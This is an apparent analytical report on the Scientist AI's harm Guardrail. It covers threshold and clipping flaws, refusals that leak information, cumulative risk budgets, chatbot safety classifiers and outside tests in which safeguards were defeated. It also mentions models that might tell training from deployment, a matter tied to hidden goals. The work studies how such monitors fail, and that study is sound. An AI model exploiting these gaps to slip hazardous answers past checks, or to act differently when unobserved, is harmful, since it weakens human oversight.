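The decision also depends on how broadly the designers define H. Suppose an answer raises the chance that someone deliberately releases a particular pathogen from 0.000001 to 0.00001. If H is that release, the log-odds rise by 2.3 and the Guardrail withholds the answer. If H is a serious epidemic from any cause, with a background probability of 1 per cent, the same answer raises its probability only from 0.010000 to 0.010009. The log-odds rise by less than 0.001, and the Guardrail releases the answer. A broad definition of harm can therefore let through an answer that makes one specific danger much more likely. Designers could reduce this problem by running the check separately for many narrow events.

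### How clipping can hide a rise

Bengio and colleagues clip probabilities before calculating log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a probability of zero would make the comparison meaningless. They raise any probability below a small number ε to ε, and lower any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε.

Suppose ε is 0.0001. In the rare-event case, the probabilities are 0.000001 without the answer and 0.00001 with it. Both are below ε, so clipping raises them to 0.0001. The calculated increase falls from 2.3 to zero, and the Guardrail releases an answer it would otherwise have withheld.

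Clipping can also shrink a rise without hiding it completely. If an answer raises the probability of H from one in a million to 160 in a million, the log-odds rise by about 5.1. With ε at 0.0001, the Guardrail instead compares 0.0001 with 0.00016 and calculates an increase of only 0.47, which is just below α. For an event that would kill a million people, this answer would add about 159 expected deaths.

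The remedy is to set ε far below any probability that matters for H, but this works only if the Predictor's numbers are precise enough. In the 2026 design, the Predictor writes its probabilities in binary with a fixed number of digits. With 16 digits, the smallest nonzero probability it can write is about 0.000015, so it could not represent either probability in the rare-event case. With 24 digits, it could represent both fairly closely.

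A hidden rise could also mislead whoever sees the result of the check. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent handling an appeal to restore a video on an online platform. Before filing a dispute, the agent consulted a guardrail that forecasts risks, which returned a risk score of zero and general advice to produce a safer next step. The agent concluded that all the conditions for filing were met and went ahead with the dispute it had planned.

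This is a single case involving an agent, but a human reader could make the same mistake with a released hypothesis. Passing the Guardrail means only that the estimated increase for one specified event was below α, not that the hypothesis is safe to publish. A calculated increase of zero may mean only that both probabilities were below ε.

### What the estimate requires of the Predictor

The rule can only be as good as the two probabilities it compares. For those to be accurate, the Predictor has to identify hazardous hypotheses, forecast what readers will do with them, and interpret H as the designers intended.

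Recognising a hazard takes great precision when the event is rare. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument measures the Predictor's error as the plain difference between its probability and the honest target's, so an error of 0.000005 is negligible. But suppose the honest target's estimates are 0.000001 if the system abstains and 0.00001 if it answers. A Predictor that gave 0.000005 in both cases would never be off by more than 0.000005, yet the Guardrail would find no increase and release the answer. To prevent this, training would have to penalise errors in the ratio between small probabilities as well as in their size.

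The Guardrail must also consider the Explainer's statements, which in the outbreak case would contain the mechanism. The published formula has no separate term for them because it only compares releasing a probability with releasing nothing.

Suppose releasing the figure of 69 per cent alone would raise the log-odds of H by 0.1, and releasing it with the explanation would raise them by 0.8. A Guardrail that checked only the figure would let both through. This gap seems easy to close, but designers would have to write the check so that the Predictor estimates the effects of releasing the figure and explanation together.

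Forecasting readers' behaviour is harder. In one simple model, with invented numbers, the mechanism causes a deliberate release only if someone with the necessary means and intent reads it (a chance of 0.001), decides to act on it (0.1) and succeeds (0.05). Multiplying these gives an added risk of 0.000005, which raises an assumed background risk of 0.00001 to 0.000015. The log-odds rise by about 0.41, so the system releases the mechanism.

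If each of the three chances were actually a quarter higher, the added risk would be nearly twice as large. The log-odds would rise by about 0.68, and the Guardrail should have withheld the answer. Errors of this size are not large for forecasts of human behaviour, particularly when the behaviour is rare and secret. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future versions might estimate the size of the Predictor's errors and adjust the threshold to match.

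The Predictor must also allow for different meanings of H. Bengio and colleagues require "semantic coverage", which means the Predictor must not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data do. The probability then reflects uncertainty about the meaning. If an answer is dangerous on one plausible reading of H, that reading makes the guardrail more likely to withhold it.

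How much a reading of H affects the average probability depends on the weight the Predictor gives that reading. Suppose the probability of H is 0.0001 if the system abstains. Answering would leave it unchanged on a narrow reading of H and raise it to 0.001 on a broad reading. If the Predictor gives the broad reading a weight of 20 per cent, the average rises to 0.00028, the log-odds increase by about 1.0, and the Guardrail withholds the answer. With a weight of 5 per cent, the average rises only to 0.000145, the log-odds increase by 0.37, and the system releases the answer. The broad reading may be the one the designers intended in both cases.

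The 2024 rule would act on the broad reading in both cases if κ were below 0.05, since it uses the most alarming interpretation that passes the plausibility test. The 2026 rule treats alarming interpretations more like the averaging guardrail from the slot-machine experiment, which was safe only with a strict threshold. Designers who want more protection could lower α or apply the 2024 rule to the different readings of H, which should be far fewer in number than theories of the world. Either change would also make the Guardrail withhold more harmless findings.

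## What a check on single answers misses

The Guardrail checks the release of one probability at a time. But a reader may get an explanation with the probability, can learn something from a refusal, and may already have seen a hundred other answers. All of these can raise the chance of the harmful event H even if no single answer reaches the per-answer threshold α.

### What a number adds to a guess

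A user who asks about a statement already has the idea, but the system's probability can help them decide whether to pursue it. Suppose someone has thought of 20 possible mechanisms, knows that exactly one works, and can find out which only through expensive tests. Testing them in random order takes 10.5 tests on average. If the system gives one mechanism a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the others, testing that mechanism first reduces the average to two.

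A probability reveals more when the statement it applies to is detailed. A combination of claims can't be more probable than any one of them, so a probability of 0.9 for a statement with ten details means that each detail is at least 90 per cent likely. In the outbreak example, a probability of 0.69 for "the pathogen there works by a different mechanism" reveals little, but the same probability for a full account of the mechanism would mean that every step in it is at least 69 per cent likely.

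Readers can sometimes work out a withheld probability from the ones released, because the probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to one. Suppose the system releases 0.14 for selective testing and 0.17 for the patients' age, but withholds the figure for the mechanism. An epidemiologist who knows that these are the only three candidates can find the missing 0.69 by subtraction.

The release rule can in principle account for all this, but only if the Predictor has information about what the reader already knows, which the question may not contain.

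### What an explanation adds to a number

Researchers will often want the reasoning behind a number, but the Explainer's statements can be more hazardous than either the question or the number. Suppose the agency asks only whether severe cases will remain unusually common, so that it can plan hospital beds. The forecast of 74 per cent reveals little, but the explanation would describe the pathogen's mechanism, which the agency didn't ask about.

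The written release rule covers only the number, and the July 2026 paper doesn't extend it to explanations. A more general definition has the Guardrail check "candidate outputs", which could include text, but Bengio and colleagues give no rule for checking text.

The rule arguably covers explanations indirectly. If the surrounding code always sends an explanation with a released number, a good Predictor would count the explanation's effects among the effects of releasing the number. But it would have to predict what the explanation contained, unless the code had already included the text in the context for the question about harm. The simplest fix is therefore to draft the explanation first, so that the Guardrail could compare three outputs: the number with its explanation, the number alone, and "noprediction".

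Removing only the dangerous statements would be harder, because the remaining ones might still be dangerous in combination. Twenty statements can be combined in more than a million ways, too many to check one by one. Withholding the whole explanation is safer, but the reader must then trust the number without it. Auditors could read the full text, though every additional reader adds some risk.

### What a refusal reveals

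A reader who knows why the system abstains can draw conclusions from an abstention, even though the release rule treats abstention as the safe choice. Suppose a user has a list of 1,000 candidate mechanisms, 10 per cent of which are viable, meaning they would work. The system abstains on 90 per cent of the viable ones and, through caution or error, on 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Viable | Not viable | Share that is viable |
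|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Candidates on which the system abstains | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Candidates on which it answers | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

An abstention therefore raises the chance that a mechanism is viable from 10 per cent to about 67 per cent. The odds rise by a factor of 18, the ratio of the two abstention rates. A more accurate Guardrail would reveal more. If it abstained on 99 per cent of the viable mechanisms and 1 per cent of the rest, an abstention would raise the chance to about 92 per cent.

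If the system abstains on an open question, such as why patients in one region are more seriously ill, the asker learns only that some answer is hazardous. But in the 2026 design every question is about a specific statement, so the asker also learns which statement the hazard concerns.

Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom thinks the book is rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

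Database researchers met the same problem when they tried to protect personal records by refusing any question whose answer would expose someone. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* lists, among the weaknesses of this method, that a refusal can itself disclose something. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with three secret numbers. A user learns that their sum is 15, then asks for the largest. The system refuses because the answer would expose one of the numbers. If the largest were 7, the user could not tell which of the three it was. The answer would expose a particular number only if all three were 5, so the refusal gives away all three.

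Informative refusals also affect the Guardrail's comparison. Suppose the chance of H is 0.0010 if the system never answers anything, 0.0018 if it abstains on one mechanism and a reader draws the obvious conclusion, and 0.0019 if it answers. Answering instead of abstaining raises the log-odds by only about 0.05, which is below the α of 0.1, so the system answers. This is reasonable for the single question, because refusing would barely reduce the risk. But the risk is now almost twice what it would be if the system had never answered anything.

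The system threshold A_safe does account for this rise. Its baseline is a system that abstains on every question, so its abstentions reveal nothing about any particular mechanism.

### Making refusals less informative

According to Shmatikov, refusals reveal nothing about the secret data if someone without access to the data could predict them from the questions and the earlier answers. A Scientist AI could meet this condition by refusing whole subjects, whatever the answer would be. If it never discussed what makes a disease severe, its refusals would not reveal which mechanisms are viable. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a database check that avoids informative refusals for questions about sums, maxima, minima and the like.

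In the example above, refusing by subject would make the system withhold the 855 answers about non-viable mechanisms that it would otherwise have given. The forbidden subject would also have to be broad enough to cover harmless questions with hazardous answers, such as the epidemiologist's. A narrow list of subjects would block fewer answers, but publishing it could help an adversary. Bostrom similarly argues that public discussion of defence becomes more useful to an enemy the better it identifies the greatest vulnerabilities.

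The system could instead refuse some harmless questions at random. The table shows the effect if it still refuses 90 per cent of questions about viable mechanisms.

| Refusal rate for non-viable mechanisms | Answers lost, out of 900 | Chance that a refused mechanism is viable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 67% |
| 20% | 180 | 33% |
| 40% | 360 | 20% |
| 90% | 810 | 10% |

Richter and Kusner (2026) study a similar trade-off in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*. An organisation that can see when auditors choose to inspect it may work out who reported it. Adding randomness to the auditors' choices can help protect the reporter, but they prove that this can never outperform auditing at random by more than δ, a limit on how much any one report may change the probabilities of what the organisation sees. A similar limit on refusals would be just as demanding. If the refusal rates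 for viable and non-viable mechanisms could differ by at most five percentage points, a system that refused 90 per cent of viable mechanisms would have to refuse at least 85 per cent of non-viable ones.

Ordinary uncertainty can partly hide the fact that a system is withholding an answer. Bengio and colleagues already recommend abstaining in safety-critical uses when uncertainty is large, so a reader who gets no answer may not know whether the system is withholding one or doesn't have a good one. This would hide less as the system improved, because it would be uncertain less often.

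Designers could also restrict who may use the system. If the system rejects people before it processes their questions, the refusal reveals nothing about any hypothesis. Approved users could then receive fuller answers with fewer abstentions. But a doctor without approval would be denied the same answers as an attacker, and an approved user might publish the system's answers.

Coarser answers can hide weakly supported explanations from every reader, but they still reveal the best-supported ones. To judge the Predictor's accuracy, Bengio and colleagues define a version that returns only "True", "False" or "Unknown". If the system used this format with cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.1, it would return "Unknown" for all three explanations of the outbreak, and the epidemiologist would learn almost nothing. After a second set of records, the mechanism's probability would be 0.96 and the system would return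 "True".

Adding random errors to the numbers has a different weakness. Dwork points out that if each answer gets a fresh error that averages zero, the errors cancel out when someone collects many answers to the same question. Giving the same answer every time does not fully solve this, because two differently worded questions can mean the same thing, and no general procedure can recognise every such pair.

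The errors may have to be large even when the questions differ. Suppose a database contains one sensitive yes-or-no entry for each of 1,000 people, and every count it returns is wrong by at most two. Dwork shows that someone with the answers to every possible counting question could correctly reconstruct at least 992 of the entries. Far fewer questions can also be enough when the errors are small. Modest errors can protect people if the number of questions is well below the number of records, so coarser answers work best when the system also limits how many it gives.

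### How small increases add up

Suppose the system releases 100 answers, and each raises the log-odds of H by 0.09. With α at 0.1, every answer passes the check. If the increases are additive, they total 9, which multiplies the odds of H by about 8,100. The table starts from a probability of one in a million.

| Answers released | Total increase in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Probability of H |
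|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.0000011 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.0000025 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 90 | 0.00009 |
| 100 | 9 | 8,100 | 0.008 |

If the starting probability were 1 per cent, the same 100 answers would raise it to nearly 99 per cent.

The increases from separate answers do not always simply add up. If two answers convey much the same information, the second adds little. Some answers are harmful only in combination. In one of Dwork's examples, a medical database answers only questions about large groups. A user asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

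If the context includes a record of past questions, the Guardrail could detect that a new answer would be dangerous in combination with an earlier one, and withhold it. This would be difficult at scale, because the Predictor accepts only questions of limited length, so the surrounding code would have to summarise a history of millions of answers. Dwork says that, for databases, checking each question against all earlier ones is computationally infeasible.

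Even a perfect record would not stop the gradual rise in the table. After 50 answers, the odds of H are 90 times what they were at the start. The Guardrail may have access to this figure, but it compares releasing the 51st answer with withholding it. Readers have the first 50 answers in both cases, so the earlier rise appears in both estimates and cancels out. The difference is again 0.09, and the system releases the answer.

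### Keeping a running risk budget

Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the answers, with either a fixed limit on each or an "online risk budget". They leave the details to future work and note that designers would first have to work out how the effects of single answers combine. If A_safe is 0.5 and the system will give 100 answers, a fixed limit would be 0.005 per answer. For a million answers it would be 0.0000005, far too small for anyone to estimate reliably.

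With a running budget, the system would subtract each answer's estimated increase from A_safe and withhold any answer whose increase exceeded the amount left. It could release five answers with increases of 0.09 each, for a total of 0.45, but not a sixth. Answers with no effect on H would subtract nothing, so harmless questions would not use up the budget. The total would be measured from before the system had answered anything, so earlier increases would no longer cancel out.

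Researchers already use such budgets in differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about each member. In Dwork's definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. The logarithm of that factor is the privacy loss, and the losses from separate answers can be added together, much like increases in log-odds.

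*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) extends this accounting to analysts who choose each question, and how much privacy loss to allow for it, after seeing earlier results. A filter stops the analysis before the total loss exceeds a limit set in advance. An odometer has no preset limit, and *DDUO* (2021), a work on measuring privacy loss while a program runs, describes it as a running upper bound on the total. The 2016 paper proves that filters can do almost as well as methods that fix all the allowed losses beforehand, while any valid odometer must sometimes give a slightly looser bound. A_safe is a limit set in advance, so enforcing it would require something like a filter. An odometer would suit a developer who wanted only to monitor how much risk a system had added.

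A risk budget would be less reliable than a privacy budget. In differential privacy, designers choose how much random error to add and can prove how much privacy each answer could lose. A risk budget would have only the Predictor's forecast of how much each hypothesis raises the risk. Suppose the Predictor estimates an increase of 0.004 for each of 100 answers, but the real increase is 0.014. The recorded total would be 0.4, within a budget of 0.5, while the real total would be 1.4. Random errors in both directions would partly cancel, but consistent underestimates like these would add up.

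Clipping could also hide the early part of a rise in probability. If the system treats every probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, it would record no increase over the first 51 answers in the example that starts at one in a million.

Designers would have to decide whether protective answers restore part of the budget. The release rule counts any answer that lowers the odds of H as a zero increase, so a finding that helped officials prevent an attack would earn no credit. Giving credit would bring the budget closer to A_safe, which limits the net effect of the whole deployment. But if the Predictor overestimated the benefits, the system could release dangerous answers it should withhold.

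Bengio and colleagues mention resetting the budget for each episode as one option. This would be risky because readers keep what they have learned. A budget of 0.5 that reset every month would total 6 over a year, enough to multiply the odds of H by about 400. Without resets, the budget would eventually run out, and a few demanding users could use it up for everyone. The system would then have to refuse every answer with a measurable risk, however useful.

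### When readers combine their answers

Giving each user a separate budget would solve that problem, but it would no longer limit the total risk. Suppose 20 users each receive five answers, and each answer adds 0.09. Each user has then used only 0.45 of a budget of 0.5, but the 100 answers together add 9.

The people who receive the answers need not be working together. Twenty research teams might publish their findings separately, and someone else could read all the papers. In an example from Shmatikov's slides, four secret values, w, x, y and z, are each either 0 or 1. One person learns that x + y + w = 1, another that y + z = 1, and a third that x + z = 1. No single answer or pair of answers determines any of the values, but all three together show that x and y are 0 and that z and w are 1.

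The example also depends on background knowledge. If the values could be any numbers, the three answers would leave many possibilities open. Dwork describes a real case in which researchers identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous insurance data, by linking the birth dates, sexes and postcodes left in the data to voter registration records.

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that people could not learn without it. Dwork explains why no useful database can meet this standard. If someone already knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, a table of average heights reveals his height, even if he is not in the database. Differential privacy therefore limits only the extra risk a person takes on by being in the database. A risk budget likewise aims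 only to limit added risk, since any system that teaches people something new may supply the missing piece of a dangerous idea.

A single budget for all users would account for pooling by treating them as one reader. It would also block many useful answers, because most users never combine what they learn. A separate budget for each institution or research field would block fewer, but it would miss people who exchange information between them. Any of these budgets would also have to depend on the Predictor's forecasts of how readers might combine its answers with published papers or the output of other AI systems.

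## How well existing safeguards catch hazardous scientific output

No one has published a test of the Scientist AI's Guardrail on hazardous science. The closest evidence comes from the filters that companies run on their chatbots, which catch most requests for familiar kinds of dangerous material. However, developers have tested these filters mainly on known hazards.

### What LawZero has built and tested

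In late November 2026, LawZero's research page described one experiment alongside its theoretical papers. The researchers tested whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters notice when someone disturbs their internal activity. While a model read one sentence, they switched off part of that activity or added random noise to it, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used the switching-off method during training, so a model that recognises it might be able to tell training from ordinary use. This is relevant to hidden goals, but the experiment did not involve hazardous knowledge, and LawZero has not published one that does.

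In his April 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that LawZero planned. One is to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to take an existing open model and continue its training with the Scientist AI's objective. The second approach is much cheaper and allows larger models, but gives up the mathematical guarantee.

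Both are meant to show that honesty improves without a loss of ability. LawZero had already found that this would be hard to measure, because most open models' benchmark scores fell after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects the models had overfitted the benchmarks.

Even if these experiments succeeded completely, they would not resolve the outbreak case, because an honest model can still underestimate the harm a stranger might do with a true answer. In Bengio's example of the Guardrail, a user asks how to build a bomb, so the danger is obvious from the question.

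LawZero now has more resources to build and test the system. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). The same month, LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany jointly committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (PR Newswire, 2026, *LawZero receives a commitment of up to $300M in joint funding*).

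Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. This will test the Predictor's forecasts of harm, but on an easier problem than disclosure, because people can soon see and record the damage when an AI agent deletes a company's files. If a published mechanism helps an attacker five years later, the designers may never learn that the Guardrail made a mistake.

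### The toxic molecules of 2022

The best-known case of a generative model producing hazardous scientific candidates comes from drug discovery. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues had a drug-design model favour predicted toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) says the work began as a thought experiment and calls it a "wake-up call" for the field.

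The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so they did not confirm that the new ones were as toxic as predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model and how many candidates it then produces. The experiment did not show that anyone could turn the candidates into a weapon.

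Some readers thought the alarm was overdone. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. If the difficulty for an attacker is making and using a weapon, listing another 40,000 candidates may hardly change the chance of an attack, even if many of the predictions are right.

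The case is also a poor match for a theory sampler, because people deliberately gave the model a harmful goal. A theory sampler would not look for toxicity unless the data led it there. Still, the experiment shows how many outputs a check may have to handle. If all 40,000 candidates were dangerous and a check stopped 99 per cent of them, 400 would get through.

Some newer molecule generators have safety filters. The paper on *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 system for designing drugs, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds, and the system filters its output for predicted heart risks, genetic damage and lethal doses in rats. A drug company would want these filters anyway, to protect patients. They help prevent accidents, but the person running the software can remove them.

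### Classifiers that screen chatbots

Companies that run chatbots on their own servers have more control because they can check each question and answer with a classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method Anthropic developed, mainly to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

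Anthropic's researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. A language model uses this list to write many example conversations, including harmless ones that resemble dangerous ones. The researchers train one classifier on these examples to check what the user writes, and another to check the answer as the chatbot produces it. The second classifier can stop an answer partway through.

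One test of safeguard classifiers used 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that drew harmful help from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 per cent.

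A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), used less compute and refused fewer requests. It checks all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one, which reads the question and answer together. The system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Reading both together should help in the outbreak case, where the question looks harmless and only the answer contains the mechanism.

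OpenAI tested a different kind of monitor, a model that reasons about whether a conversation breaks the company's rules on biological risks. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that testers spent about 1,000 hours looking for unsafe conversations, and that the monitor would have blocked all but 4 of the 309 they collected, or 98.7 per cent. Because the sample is small for measuring such rare failures, the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 per cent by the usual statistical calculation, even if future conversations resembled those in the test. OpenAI also noted that the figure does not account for people who try again after a refusal.

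All these figures come from the companies that built the safeguards, and they measure different things. A classifier may miss more of the prompts designed to defeat it than naive requests. Biologists may be refused much more often than the low refusal rate on general traffic suggests. None of the tests measures how often a classifier stops a true, new and dangerous explanation that an honest researcher asked for.

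### Different access for different users

Developers can also offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

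Giving qualified researchers access to a separate version can greatly reduce the number of harmless questions that are blocked. Suppose the public version would block 50,000 harmless questions a month, and 60 per cent of them come from researchers who qualify for the separate version. If those researchers switch, 20,000 blocked questions remain. The developer could then make the public safeguards stricter without obstructing as much research.

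Passing a question to a weaker model suits general users, who may still get a helpful answer, but it is riskier in a system that explains data. A weaker model might miss the pathogen's mechanism and, like the system with an edited prior, give the epidemiologist a false explanation. She would have no reason to doubt the explanation unless she knew a weaker model had answered.

The epidemiologist's agency would probably qualify for the less restricted version, and it should. But nobody can tell from an application whether the agency's next question will uncover a new hazard, so a system built for discovery would still need to check its answers to approved users.

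### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers have mostly examined whether determined people can get past safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had done so in every system it tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

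Open-weight models, which anyone can download, do much worse. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 popular open-weight models in August 2026 and found that people could defeat the built-in safeguards of all of them.

These results are relevant to deliberate misuse but much less so to the outbreak question, because the epidemiologist is not trying to bypass safeguards. A safeguard could withstand weeks of attack and still fail to detect hazardous information in an honest answer to her.

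### Why rare hazards cause so many false alarms

A classifier with a small error rate can still raise many false alarms when almost all queries are harmless. Suppose a system receives 10 million queries, of which 100 are hazardous, and its classifier catches 99 per cent of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would catch 99 hazardous queries and flag about 50,000 harmless ones.

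Suppose a safeguard catches 99 of 100 hazards but also withholds answers to about 50,000 harmless queries. Only about one in 500 of the withheld answers is hazardous, so a flagged answer is still probably safe.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless answers withheld | Hazards caught | Share of flags that are real hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 99 | 1.9% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 99 | 17% |
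| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

People could review the flagged answers and release the harmless ones. At five minutes each, 50,000 reviews would take more than 4,000 hours. Each reviewer would need enough expertise to recognise the rare hazard after hundreds of false alarms, and would be exposed to the hazardous information by reading it.

A second, more careful classifier can reduce the number of harmless answers withheld. Suppose it examines only the flagged answers, clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones and keeps blocking 99 per cent of the hazardous ones. The number of harmless answers withheld falls from 50,000 to 2,500, while the number of hazards missed rises from one to about two. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a single hazardous answer can do. If one could cause an epidemic, missing one more might do more harm than withholding a great many useful answers.

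The overall false-alarm rate can also make a classifier look better than it would be in a laboratory. If 1 per cent of the 10 million queries concern biology, and all the false alarms fall among them, a classifier with a rate of 0.5 per cent wrongly refuses half of the biology questions. Even at 0.05 per cent, it would refuse one in twenty. The users of a Scientist AI would ask about biology, chemistry and medicine all day, so a false-alarm rate measured on general chatbot traffic could greatly understate how often the system would wrongly refuse them.

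Hazardous answers might also be more common from a system that looks for undiscovered mechanisms. If 10,000 of the 10 million queries had hazardous answers, rather than 100, a classifier with 99 per cent detection would miss 100 of them instead of one. About one in six of its flags would be correct, a much higher share than with 100 hazardous answers. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for such a system.

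### Hazards that nobody has catalogued

Developers train and test classifiers on hazards that experts can describe. This works for known weapons and well-studied pathogens, and probably for close variations on them, but a new mechanism might not resemble any of the examples. The answer to the outbreak question could read like any other discussion of why some patients become more seriously ill, and a classifier strict enough to block it might also block a lot of ordinary medical writing.

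Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of hazards of familiar kinds but only half of the new ones. If a tenth of the hazards are new, its overall detection rate is 94 per cent. If nine-tenths are new, as they might be in a system designed for discovery, the rate falls to 55 per cent. A test containing only familiar hazards would give a rate of 99 per cent in both cases.

The Guardrail forecasts an answer's consequences instead of comparing the answer with known examples, so it might recognise a dangerous mechanism even if no one had labelled a similar one dangerous. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a model that learns the causal structure of the world should cope better with unfamiliar situations, and he wants guardrails that remain reliable when questions differ from the training data. There is good reason to expect some improvement, since the laws of chemistry are the same for new molecules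 as for old ones. But the consequences also depend on how readers respond, and there are few data on how people have used dangerous discoveries.

Designers could test this ability by training a system only on records from before a certain year, then giving its Guardrail a mixture of harmless findings and findings that experts later recognised as hazardous. A modern language model would be unsuitable because its training data already includes evidence from after that year. LawZero's plan to train small models from scratch could let designers control the training data, though models that small might not be capable enough in biology for a fair test.

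The main difficulty would be finding enough cases. If the Guardrail recognised all of 20 past hazards, its true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Researchers would need it to recognise 299 hazards without a miss to show that the rate was below 1 per cent. They could assemble more cases by leaving whole classes of known hazards out of training and testing on those, but a class that experts already know how to define may be easier to recognise than a new one. Anyone who built such a test would also have to keep it secret, because it would be a catalogue of dangerous discoveries.

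Bengio and colleagues list several experiments for future work, including tests of whether the Predictor is suitably cautious and whether it understands statements as people intend them. These would help but would not replace a test on hazardous findings new to the system.

### Forecasting the harm of a new finding

No published study seems to measure how accurately models or experts can predict the harm from a particular new discovery. Two related studies suggest which parts of the task may be feasible.

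Models can be good at predicting what an experiment will find. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed language models and 171 neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one real and one with an altered result. The models chose the real one 81 per cent of the time and the experts 63 per cent. Models have improved a lot since then. A Guardrail would need this skill to judge whether a mechanism is likely to work, but it would also have to foresee who might use it and how.

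For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how AI would affect the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the models and on orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

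In log-odds, the units the Guardrail uses, a rise in risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is an increase of about 1.6, and a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent is an increase of about 0.3. If the experts are right, safeguards could offset most of the added risk, but their forecast covers a general AI ability and can't be used to estimate the effect of a single answer.

No one can yet score the forecasts of epidemics, but the participants also predicted when AI would match the virologists, and most thought it would not happen before 2030. The institute's collaborators then ran the test and found that a model available in 2025 already matched them. Specialists in these risks had misjudged a technical question with a fairly clear answer. The harm from a new hypothesis is harder to predict because it also depends on what a few unknown people choose to do.

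Even with complete records, it would take a long time to learn whether a Guardrail's estimates were right. Suppose it estimates that releasing a certain kind of finding has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing disaster, and the real chance is two in a thousand. Someone would need to observe roughly 8,000 such releases to detect the difference reliably, and about 16 disasters would have occurred by then. Designers therefore have to check the separate steps of the forecast, such as whether a mechanism works and how many people could use it, and rely on judgement for the rest. Experts can disagree widely in these judgements, as Urbina and colleagues and von Csefalvay did over the toxic molecules.

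## When a true finding should be withheld

A finding that could cause harm may also protect people or cure them, so even a perfect forecast of the harm would not be enough to decide whether to withhold the finding. The Scientist AI's release rule is based only on the net change in the probability of the harmful event H, so it includes a benefit only if that benefit makes H less likely.

### Findings that help attackers and defenders

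Suppose H is an epidemic that someone causes deliberately within the next ten years, and its probability is 0.0001 if the system withholds the outbreak mechanism. Publishing the mechanism would add 0.00002 by helping attackers and subtract 0.00005 by helping officials develop a vaccine and detect the strain early. The probability of H would fall to 0.00007 and its log-odds would fall by about 0.36, so the system releases the answer. If the Guardrail counted only the help to attackers, the log-odds would rise by 0.18, which exceeds a per-answer threshold α of 0.1, and it would withhold the answer.

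The decision can be reversed if attackers can act sooner. Suppose the original risk is spread evenly over the ten years, attackers would use the mechanism in the first two, and a vaccine would take two years to develop.

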